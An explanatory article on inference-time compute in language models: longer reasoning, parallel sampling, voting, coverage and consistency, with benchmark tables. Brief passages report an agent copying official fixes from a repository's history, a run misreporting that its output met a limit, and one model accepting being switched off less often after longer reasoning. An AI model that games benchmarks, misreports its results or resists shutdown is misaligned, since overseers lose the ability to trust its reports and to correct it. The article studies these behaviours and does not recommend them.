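# Spending more compute per answer: longer reasoning, parallel sampling and the reliability of large language models

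## What spending more compute on one answer means

Inference-time compute is the computation a language model uses to answer a question after training. The amount can vary even when the model's weights (the numbers that training set) stay the same. The model can write a one-line reply, work through several pages first, or answer the question forty times and return the most common answer. Researchers use the terms inference-time scaling and test-time scaling for using more of this compute to get better answers. In *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) sees a forerunner in the older machine-learning practice of combining several models, and writes that every major provider of language models now relies on some form of inference-time scaling.

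One reason to spend more compute on an answer is the hope that a cheap model run for longer can replace a more expensive one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* with five cheap models and a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, which answered each problem once. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the cheap model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 46 right with one attempt per problem. It got 52 right when it made three attempts at each problem, then read all three and chose one. Opus got 57 right at about 10 cents a problem, while Flash with three attempts cost nearly 18 cents. The extra compute seems to have made Flash more accurate, though six problems in a single run is a small margin, and in this case it did not save money.

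### Why two runs can differ

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It writes them one at a time. At each step the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a routine called the decoder picks one token to add to the text. The next step starts from the longer text.

The probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature, so a low T widens the gaps between scores and a high T narrows them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer-service program with four possible next steps: looking up the order (score 2.5), escalating the case (1.35), asking a question (1.0) and refusing (−1.0). At T = 1, the program looks up the order 63.7% of the time and refuses 1.9% of the time. At T = 0.5, the lookup rises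 to 86.9%. At T = 2, it falls to 45.3% and refusal rises to 7.9%. At temperature zero, the decoder takes the highest-scoring token.

Two runs of this program at T = 1 would choose the same step only about 47% of the time. Most tokens in ordinary text are far more predictable, but small differences add up over a long text. If two runs that had matched so far picked the same next token 99.9% of the time, they would still match after 5,000 tokens in fewer than one case in a hundred. After the first mismatch, the two runs have different text to continue and can diverge further. Often only the wording changes, but the substance can change too. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that asks for active records in one run and for active or pending records in another.

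Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers to the same request. Servers process several users' requests together in batches, whose size varies with traffic. Computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and batch size affects the order. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that difference can change which one ranks higher. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, reports a test in which one model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When the researchers replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that ignore batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. *How Much Determinism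 Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that a lot of testing software still assumes output at temperature zero is repeatable.

With the newest models, users may be unable to control the temperature. According to LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to many companies' models, GPT-6 Astra accepts no temperature setting while its reasoning is on, and Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any value but the default.

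### Longer and wider

A chain of reasoning is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. It helps for much the same reason that paper helps a person with long multiplication. To answer 4,837 × 692 at once, a model has to produce 3,347,204 from the question alone. If it first writes 4,837 × 700 = 3,385,900 and 4,837 × 8 = 38,696, it has only a subtraction left, because it reads what it has already written at each step. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) uses "reasoning model" to mean a model that routinely produces such text. OpenAI tells its customers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per answer, and bills for them although customers using its programming interface cannot see them.

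Longer reasoning means extending a single chain of reasoning. Users usually ask for this through a reasoning effort setting, which makes the model reason for less or more time before it answers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a blunter method called budget forcing. Whenever the model is about to end its reasoning, the software replaces the end marker with the word "Wait", and the model continues reasoning.

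Longer reasoning puts all the extra compute into a single chain of thought. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that if the chain begins with a misreading, the model has to catch and repair it within text the misreading has already shaped. In *A Survey on Parallel Reasoning*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) use the term "prefix trap" for cases where a model commits early to one path and cannot leave it.

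Going wider means producing several complete attempts, or samples, and turning them into one answer. Each sample starts from the question without access to the others, so a bad start in one doesn't affect the rest. Total compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, N, but the wait need not, since a company can run the samples in parallel and the user waits only for the slowest. A single long chain can't be sped up this way, because each token depends on the ones before it.

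Parallel sampling becomes inefficient when the model almost never succeeds. If one attempt in a hundred is right, it takes 69 samples to have an even chance of getting a correct answer. If one in a thousand is right, it takes 693. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives this as the main argument for longer reasoning, because once the easy problems are solved, each further problem tends to take exponentially more compute to solve by sampling alone.

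Many systems combine the two, for instance by drawing several long samples. Others score unfinished chains, drop the weak ones and spend the compute on the rest. This saves tokens, but if the system drops every chain that was heading for the right answer, continuing the others won't recover it.

A system that goes wide has to finish somehow, and there are three basic ways to do it.

The software can vote by reading off the final answer from each sample and returning the most common one. This is usually called majority vote or self-consistency, though the winner needs only more votes than any other answer and may have well under half. Counting takes almost no compute, but voting works only where answers can match exactly, as numbers and multiple-choice letters do.

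A system can spend extra compute on checking its samples. A checker is anything that scores or accepts a sample, such as a suite of tests for a program, a proof checker, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), or another language model that reads the attempt. Running tests takes little compute, but Yang and colleagues observe that using a language model as a judge can take as much as generating another answer.

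A system can also merge the samples by having a model read them all and write a new answer. This suits essays, plans and research reports, where samples are unlikely to match word for word. Merging can produce a correct answer that none of the samples contained, but it can also introduce errors into one that was already correct.

All of this assumes that the system can discard failed attempts. A software agent that has sent an email or changed a customer's record cannot undo the action and try again. For such tasks, Yang and colleagues had the models compare several plans and then carry out one.

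### Accuracy, coverage and consistency

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 90% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. Its accuracy on that question, also written pass@1, is 90%. If it tries four times, the chance that at least one attempt is right, called coverage or pass@4, is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%. The chance that all four are right, called consistency or pass^4, is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. For a question with success rate p and k attempts, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^k and consistency is p^k, so more attempts raise coverage and lower consistency without any change to the model.

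| Accuracy of one attempt | Coverage over four | Consistency over four |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 93.75% | 6.25% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 0.01% |

Which figure matters depends on the job. A programmer with good tests cares about coverage, because the tests can filter out the failures. A shop whose automated agent handles the same kind of refund all day cares about consistency. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents that deal with simulated customers, introduced pass^k for this kind of work.

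The formulas apply to a single question, not to an average over many. Two models can both score 90% on a test when one has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly and the other is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Over four tries, the first has 99.99% coverage and 65.6% consistency. The second has 90% for both, so repeated attempts don't improve its results.

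Real models fall somewhere between. Hariri and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-oss, at high effort, answer 3,600 graduate-level questions 80 times each. The average attempt was right 45.0% of the time. Had every question carried that same 45% chance, coverage over 80 tries would have been as good as complete and consistency as good as zero. Coverage was in fact 81.9% and consistency 9.5%. On 341 questions the model was right all 80 times, and on 650 it was never right. (Never in 80 tries is not quite never. A question with a 2% success rate would still come up empty about one time in five.)

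A system that votes or checks has to return one of its samples, so its final accuracy is coverage multiplied by the share of covered questions on which it picks a correct sample. Selection loss is the gap between coverage and final accuracy. Hariri and colleagues ran 20 models on 120 competition problems, and the model with the highest single-attempt accuracy was right 75.6% of the time. Its 80 samples included a correct answer for 91.7% of the problems, but voting over them gave 78.3%, a gain of less than 3 of the possible 16 points. Merging can in principle exceed coverage, since the merged answer need not be any of the samples.

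### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Two invented cases show why a vote sometimes helps so little. In the first, a model does the multiplication above without writing down any steps. It gets the right answer, 3,347,204, in four of ten runs. In each of the other six it drops a carry in a different place, giving six different wrong numbers. These errors are random, meaning they vary from run to run. The right answer gets four votes and each wrong one gets one, so the vote returns the right answer even though most of the samples were wrong.

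The other case is a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the familiar version, a game-show host who knows where the prize is opens a losing door, and the player does better by switching to the remaining one. In the variant, the host does not know where the prize is, randomly opens one of the doors the player did not pick, and happens to reveal a losing one. Switching now makes no difference. Suppose the model mistakes this for the familiar puzzle and answers "switch" in nine runs out of ten. This is a systematic error, a wrong answer the model gives most of the time, and running the model more times does not remove it.

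Repeating the question makes this worse. With five samples and a majority vote, the system answers "switch" 99.1% of the time, up from 90% for a single run, so accuracy drops from 10% to under 1%. On a question the model gets right 90% of the time, the same vote raises accuracy to 99.1%. Voting makes the system more consistent in both cases because it strengthens the model's most frequent answer, but it improves accuracy only when that answer is right.

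Agreement among the samples doesn't show which case one is in either. Nine of the ten samples agree on the wrong answer to the puzzle, while only four agree on the right answer to the multiplication. A good checker could still help find the right answer to the puzzle, since ten samples would include at least one correct answer about 65% of the time. But a checker that is a language model may also mistake the puzzle for the familiar one and mark the correct sample wrong.

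### A short history

Sampling many solutions and picking one dates back to at least 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to choose the correct answer from many generated solutions to mathematics problems. In 2022 Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out short reasoning steps before its answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) combined this with sampling and a vote, and reported gains on all four models it covered. In 2024 Brown and colleagues, in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves, rises with the number of samples. That year OpenAI also released o1, which made long reasoning popular. DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later, with a published recipe for training such models.

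By 2026 users could choose either direction as a setting. OpenAI lists effort levels from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them, and a separate "pro" mode that does more work per answer. Raschka describes an "Ultra" setting on GPT-5.6 that splits the work among four subagents. Anthropic's *Effort* documents five levels for its Claude models and explains that a level is a signal to the model, not a strict limit on tokens. Even at the lowest level, Claude still reasons about hard enough problems, though less than it would at a higher one.

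## Letting one chain of reasoning run longer

A reasoning effort setting works only on a model that has already learned to reason at length. Companies teach this mainly through reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. The model writes a chain of reasoning and an answer, a program compares the answer with the known solution or runs the code, and training adjusts the weights to make chains like the successful ones more likely. People don't have to write example reasoning for the model to copy. If chains that include a second calculation end in correct answers more often, second calculations become more common and chains get longer.

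The usual reward depends only on whether the answer is right, not on the length of the text before it. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* that no finite average length is optimal under such a reward, because extra text carries no penalty and gives the model another chance to catch a mistake.

Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. Suppose a model's current answer is right with probability p. If one more round of checking corrects a wrong answer with probability r and makes a right one wrong with probability s, accuracy changes by (1 − p)r − ps. With r at 20% and s at 1%, the extra round adds 3.2 percentage points on hard questions that the model gets right 80% of the time, but subtracts 0.8 points on easy questions that it gets right 99% of the time.

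Zhai and colleagues recommend subtracting a penalty, λT, from the reward, where T is the length of the chain and λ sets how heavily length is penalised. Several developers already do something like this to build their effort settings, according to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026). Moonshot penalised Kimi K3 for going over a token budget on each problem. Thinking Machines gave its model Inkling a numerical effort value during training and penalised it for every token. DeepSeek trained specialist models with different length penalties, then taught DeepSeek-V4 to imitate them. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow effort keywords in its instructions, and Qwen3 relies on software that interrupts the reasoning when a budget runs out. A "high" setting therefore means something different on each model, and Sun and colleagues point out that this kind of training doesn't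 guarantee a better result on any particular question at a higher setting.

Budget forcing, the "Wait" method, needs no such training. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy rises at first as the chain gets longer, but then the output becomes repetitive and accuracy falls. It also cites measurements in which models lengthened their reasoning mostly by revising what they had written, and the number of "Wait"s rose in proportion to length.

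### What the extra text does

A longer chain lets a model try another approach, check a result and go back. In the multiplication from the previous section, a model that has reached 3,347,204 by subtraction can also work out 4,837 × 600 + 4,837 × 92, which is 2,902,200 + 445,004 and gives the same total. If the totals had differed, the model could have gone back to look for the mistake. Recalculating by a different method is a better check than rereading the earlier steps because it is less likely to repeat the same mistake.

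When the model is an agent working on a computer, extra effort also means more actions. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues counted an average of 14.7 calls to the model per task at low effort and 28.4 at the "xhigh" level. They also counted how often Claude Sonnet 5 planned, ran or confirmed a check during tasks in a command-line terminal. Between its lowest and highest effort levels, the average rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

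A check can also test the wrong thing. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's highest-effort run reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the external test showed that it did not, while the low-effort run passed.

Some of the gain from effort can come from finding the answer instead of working it out. In the original version of one software benchmark, the project's history contained the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, the model's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

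It is hard to tell from single runs how an effort setting affects any one task. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 terminal tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, where it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort but failed eight it had solved. Those eight losses may be noise, since Sun and colleagues ran a different set of tasks four times each and found reversals of this kind about as often as chance would produce them.

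### Easy questions, many times over

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how effort affects reliability, with enough repetition to separate the two kinds of error. The test, which Google researchers published in November 2026, has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but not the task. For every original in the final set, at least three of four people answered correctly with no more than pen and paper. Each model answered every prompt six times.

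The main score is a family consistency score, the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right four times each. The researchers estimate it from six runs per prompt, using the share of possible sets of four runs that contain no mistake. If five of a prompt's six runs are right, only 5 of the 15 possible sets are all correct, so one wrong answer in a family's 24 runs cuts that family's score from 100% to 33%.

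GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models in the main ranking, had an accuracy of 97.8% and a family consistency of 92.4%. If Astra had the same 97.8% chance of success on every prompt, it would succeed 16 times in a row only about 70% of the time. Its family consistency is higher than that because its mistakes fall on a small number of prompts. The table compares four models at low effort and at the highest effort tested. Companies count reasoning tokens differently, so that column can only be used to compare models from the same company.

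| Model and effort | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Coverage over four | Consistency over four | Family consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 14 | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, xhigh | 204 | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 29 | 90.9% | 95.6% | 84.4% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 6,616 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low | 32 | 79.3% | 86.4% | 71.4% | 35.3% |
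| Claude Sonnet 5.5, max | 6,340 | 91.7% | 94.5% | 89.2% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, low | 787 | 96.9% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, xhigh | 9,852 | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |

Astra's coverage was 97.9% at both settings, but its consistency over four attempts rose from 90.7% to 97.5%. Longer reasoning removed nearly all of its random errors and left the systematic ones, on about 2% of prompts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also became more consistent, but unlike Astra's, its coverage also rose, by eight points, so longer reasoning let it solve some prompts that it had almost never solved before. Averaged over the 18 models at their highest effort, about half of the shortfall in family consistency came from prompts a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest from prompts it got right only some of the time.

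A little reasoning improves scores a lot on questions like these. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% on family consistency with no reasoning tokens, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high. This may help explain why some models gained nothing from higher effort. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen already used 787 and 601 reasoning tokens at low effort, and their scores at xhigh were about a point lower, which is within the noise. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon used 29 and 0 tokens at low effort, and they gained 17.4 and 19.9 points. The smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash is an exception, since it started from 861 tokens and still gained 17.2 points.

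Long reasoning can also reach the output limit before the model gives an answer. This happened to Claude Haiku 5.5 in 2.0% of runs, spread over 14.7% of the families. A family with any such run cannot score 16 out of 16.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in a trial group had failed, so the scores measure performance on known weak spots, not in everyday use. They also tested people only on the original prompts, once each, so there is no human score for 16 out of 16 correct.

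### Where more reasoning helps least

In *Humanity's First Exam*, the gains from higher effort depended heavily on the kind of question. Gemini 4 Carbon's family consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and algorithms, a category that includes sorting lists and following formatting rules, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. All 21 models that Kelly and colleagues ran at several effort levels did better on the mathematical families at their highest effort than at low. On vision, ten of the 21 did worse, mostly by small amounts. The largest drop was Gemini 4 Hydrogen's, from 62.1% to 47.9%. Its overall score barely changed because it improved on mathematical and spatial questions.

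A likely reason is that a longer chain works on information the model has already taken in. If the model has miscounted the keys on a ring, careful arithmetic on that count gives a wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to sort all the wrong answers in the test, and it classified about 73% of them as errors of visual perception.

Other tests with pictures give mixed results. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports that raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to xhigh increased accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6% on 85 visual questions and multiplied the cost of each question nearly a hundredfold. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two models answered the same 200 questions at low and high effort. The model listed as Sol scored 59.5% at low effort and 74.0% at high effort, while Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%.

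*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found larger gains on 125 spatial puzzles that a model solves by clicking and dragging on a screen. From the lowest effort level to the highest, Claude Sonnet 5.5's success rate rose 44.8 points to 74.4%, GPT-6 Sol's rose 24 points to 52.8%, and GPT-6 Astra's rose 16 points to 83.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved about 30% to 34% of the puzzles at every level.

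Ding and colleagues examined 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3 and two Qwen models, whose full reasoning can be read. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the attempts, and a researcher who checked 50 of them agreed with 92% of the labels. In 68% of the attempts, the deciding mistake, such as misreading the screen, appeared within the first two steps. The models questioned this mistake in 89% of attempts but dropped it in 7.5%. In 58 attempts a model worked out the correct solution while reasoning, and in 36 of those it went back to its first, wrong one.

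The models also described details that were not in the screenshot, in 58% of the failed attempts with the shortest reasoning and 85% of those with the longest. This shows that a chain can contain a lot of checking without any new evidence, which is an example of the prefix trap. Because the figures cover only failures, they don't show how often the same models recovered from an early mistake and solved the puzzle.

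### Questions that longer reasoning makes worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tried to build tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. In the controlled setup, they asked the model for a particular reasoning budget. In the natural setup, they let the model decide how long to reason, drew five samples per question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks. The models included Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, all from 2025.

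The simplest task in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* was counting. In one example, which the researchers posted on the Alignment Forum, you have an apple and an orange, and a friend gives you a riddle saying there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange. The question is how many fruits you have, and the answer is two. With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. In the controlled setup, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, while o3's stayed fairly stable. In the natural setup, with five distracting sentences in the prompt, R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest samples to 30% on its longest. When the distractors were snippets of Python code, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, R1's hardly changed, and o3's improved with longer reasoning.

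The researchers then tested trivial questions worded to resemble famous puzzles. One states that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. Opus 4 and R1 again did worse with longer reasoning. They often recognised the birthday paradox and then applied its solution. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy here, most of all for o3, apparently because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

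In another task, models predicted a student's grade from facts about their life, such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study hours correlated most strongly with real grades (0.73). As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Results across the other models were mixed, and Qwen3-32B improved. Showing the models a few students with their real grades largely removed the problem.

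The last main task was a set of 200 logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who has which property. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, accuracy rose and fell without a clear trend. When the models chose their own length, longer samples were less accurate for all three models. In the shortest samples the models worked through the clues in order, while in the longest they kept testing new guesses and reconsidering steps that were already right.

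Gema and colleagues also asked the models how they felt about being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed about level for R1. Trends on the other safety questions were mostly weak or noisy.

Some readers objected in the LessWrong discussion of *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that ranking samples by length controls for question difficulty, but not for whether the model got stuck in a particular run. A run may be long because it went wrong. This weakens the evidence from the logic puzzles and from R1's fall in accuracy on the counting task, since both effects were clear only when models chose their own reasoning length. The objection matters less for Opus 4 on the counting task, where accuracy also fell when the researchers set the reasoning budget.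 That fall is also consistent with the effect of checking answers, because a model that is nearly perfect at first has few errors to fix and could change many correct answers to wrong ones.

The closest tests from 2026 use different questions. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) ranked five samples by length. Longer samples did worse on two benchmarks and better on two others, but when the researchers added misleading passages, longer samples did worse on all of them, for every model. The same objection about stuck runs applies to this test. *Humanity's First Exam*, which changed the effort setting itself, found that newer models got better at easy text questions with more reasoning. But the old failure persisted in 8% of wrong answers, where the model solved the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise instead of reading what the prompt said.

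Results for agents are also mixed. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised the overall scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. All six handled conflict worse and gave in more often at high effort than at the default. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) tested Kimi K3 at four effort levels and found that more reasoning did not always lead to more successes.

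### Reasoning past the answer

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They cut finished chains from six open models at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each partial chain. This gives an accuracy curve for each chain, from no reasoning to all of it. They did this for 16 chains per question, on tests of mathematics, science and programming.

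On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy at the end of the chain was 9.03 points below the peak. Most of the later steps didn't change accuracy, and among those that did, falls became more common relative to gains.

The nine points overstate the harm, because Guan and colleagues picked the peak after seeing the results. If a chain's accuracy were exactly 50% at every point, values measured from only 16 answers at each of 20 cuts would still scatter by about 12 points, and the highest would on average be more than 20 points above 50%. The end of the chain would then look much worse than the peak even though accuracy had not changed. Measured values scatter less when nearly every answer is right, which may partly explain why the measured loss was 1.83 points on one set of mathematics problems and 16.98 on graduate-level science questions. People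 using a model also can't see where the peak was, so the nine-point figure is an upper limit on what better stopping could recover from these chains.

Zhai and colleagues measured something similar on chains that ended in a correct answer. They cut each chain after its first step, its second step and so on, and looked for the earliest point at which the model got the problem right when forced to answer. Across four models and two mathematics tests, between 61% and 93% of the steps came after that point. In six of the eight combinations of model and test, the first step alone was enough for a correct answer in at least half of the chains.

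Much of this redundancy may show only that the problems were easy for the models. If a model would have answered correctly straight away, any further reasoning will look redundant. The redundant share was lower on the hardest problems in one of the tests, but still 46% to 85%. When Zhai and colleagues gave the same partial chains to a different model, GPT-4o mini, the share fell to between 31% and 60%, so some of the shortened chains were enough only for the model that wrote them. A later step can also be worth having even if it changes nothing, because the model can't predict which of its checks will find a mistake.

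### Longer chains and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail do so in the same way each time or in a different way each time. They split a model's error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer, and corresponds to systematic error. Variance is how far individual answers scatter around that average, and corresponds to random error. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total that comes from variance:

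error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

One version of the calculation uses squared distances. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that always picks the same wrong option has a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 0, so its error-incoherence is 0%. A model that is right 70% of the time and picks each wrong option 10% of the time has a squared bias of 0.12 and a variance of 0.48, so its error-incoherence is 80%. The second model has the higher error-incoherence even though it is far more accurate, because the measure describes what kind of errors a model makes, not how many.

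Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, software tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 samples per question. Errors were more random on questions the models reasoned about for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the comparison cannot show that longer reasoning made the errors more random.

They then split the samples for each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Both groups had similar accuracy, but the errors in the longer group were clearly more random. This rules out question difficulty as the explanation, but the result is still a correlation. A run may be long because the reasoning has gone off course, just as in the natural setup of the inverse-scaling study.

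Measuring the effect of extra reasoning requires changing the budget while keeping the questions the same. When Hägele and colleagues did this on graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose and errors became slightly less random for every model except Sonnet 4. This is the opposite of the correlation between longer chains and more random errors. It agrees with Astra's results on *Humanity's First Exam*, where higher effort removed random errors and left the systematic ones. A long chain on a hard question is therefore a sign that the answer may vary from run to run, but cutting the budget would not make it more stable.

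The researchers also reduced randomness more directly, by drawing 320 samples from o4-mini for each science question and averaging the probabilities it gave to the options in groups of up to 32 samples. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, as statistical theory predicts, and bias stayed the same. In the example above, averaging eight samples would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.06 and leave the squared bias at 0.12. For the model that always picks the same wrong option, averaging would change nothing.

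## Sampling several answers and taking a vote

Most users never see a model's probabilities, so they can't average them as Hägele and colleagues did with o4-mini, but a majority vote has much the same effect. The software samples the model N times at a temperature above zero, groups the final answers that mean the same thing, ignoring the reasoning before them, and returns the answer with the largest group.

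A vote can go wrong if the program that counts it misreads the answers or groups them badly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, at first used a rule that looked for the first letter in a reply to a multiple-choice question. The rule misread replies from wordy models, which put the measured accuracy of one, Llama 4 Maverick, off by 26 percentage points. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found a model that seemed to give 20 different answers to questions with four options, until he removed the replies that matched none of the options. To see how grouping can change the result, suppose four samples out of ten end in "0.4", three in "0.5" and three in "1/2". A program that compares the text returns 0.4, while one that compares the values returns 0.5, with six votes. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents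 via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) describes the same effect, in which merging different spellings of the right answer makes it win a vote it would otherwise lose.

### The first results

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* includes a problem about Henry, who stops twice on a 60-mile ride, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. The task is to find the distance between the stops. At temperature zero, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One of its samples reached the correct answer, 25, by subtracting both 20 and 15 from 60. Another did so by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. The researchers hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when their steps differ, tend to lead to the same answer more often than incorrect ones do.

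"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" compared a vote over 40 samples per question, drawn at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, with a single answer at temperature zero. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, PaLM's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4% and that of a version of GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%. The weakest model, UL2-20B, went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Most of the gain came within the first five or ten samples.

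These large gains came from models that made many random errors, and newer models have less to gain. Althoubi had eight open models answer 500 competition mathematics problems eight times each. The four that wrote out long reasoning were right on 94.8% to 96.4% of single attempts, and voting added 1.1 points on average. The four that did not were right on 84.4% to 90.2%, and voting added 3.5 points. Voting corrected about a quarter of the errors in both groups, so the reasoning models gained less because they had fewer errors to correct.

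A plain count ignores how confident the model was in each sample, so researchers have tried many ways of weighting the votes. In the 2022 study, weighting each sample by the probability the model had given its text, adjusted for length, scored 74.1% with PaLM on GSM8K, against 74.4% for a plain count. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, a total of 280 combinations. None beat the plain count after he corrected for the number of comparisons. The weighted votes gave the same answer as the plain count 98.5% of the time, and when the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

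### What a vote converges on

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet analysed majority voting in a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. Suppose each member is right with the same probability p, and the members decide independently. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 if p is above one half and falls toward 0 if p is below it. With p at 60%, the majority is right 68% of the time with five voters and about 98% with 101. With p at 40%, the figures are 32% and 2%.

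Language models are often asked questions with more than two possible answers. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic democracy*, extended the theorem to plurality voting over many options, where the answer with the most votes wins. The right answer then only has to be more likely than each individual wrong answer, which is why the vote in the earlier multiplication example was right even though most of the samples were wrong.

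A vote therefore converges on the model's commonest answer, whether or not that answer is right. How fast depends on the lead. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a simple bound. If the commonest answer leads the runner-up by a margin g, and there are A possible answers, a vote of N samples fails to return the commonest one with probability at most

(A − 1) × e^(−Ng²/2).

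The error shrinks exponentially in N, but the exponent depends on the square of the margin, so under this bound half the margin requires four times as many samples for the same error. When a model gives the right answer 55% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 45%, a vote of five samples is right 59% of the time and a vote of 101 is right about 84% of the time.

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) proves a tighter bound on the vote's chance of error. It also proves that when a wrong answer is the most common, the vote's chance of returning the right one shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. For questions with two possible answers, both bounds reduce to [2√(p(1 − p))]^N, where p is the chance that a single sample is right and N is the number of samples. The vote's chance of error is therefore at most 0.6^N on a question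 that the model gets right 90% of the time, and its chance of success is at most 0.8^N on one that the model gets right 20% of the time.

### A worked example

A hypothetical test mixes those two kinds of question. The model is right 90% of the time on 80% of the questions and 20% of the time on the other 20%, and every question has only one possible wrong answer. A single attempt is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% of the time. The table shows the results when the system takes a vote instead. The last two columns cover four separate tries at each question, each with its own vote. The final column counts four matching answers, right or wrong.

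| Samples per vote | Right on the 80% | Right on the 20% | Accuracy | Consistency over four | Same answer all four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 20.0% | 76.0% | 52.5% | 60.7% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 10.4% | 79.8% | 71.4% | 84.3% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 5.8% | 80.5% | 77.3% | 93.0% |
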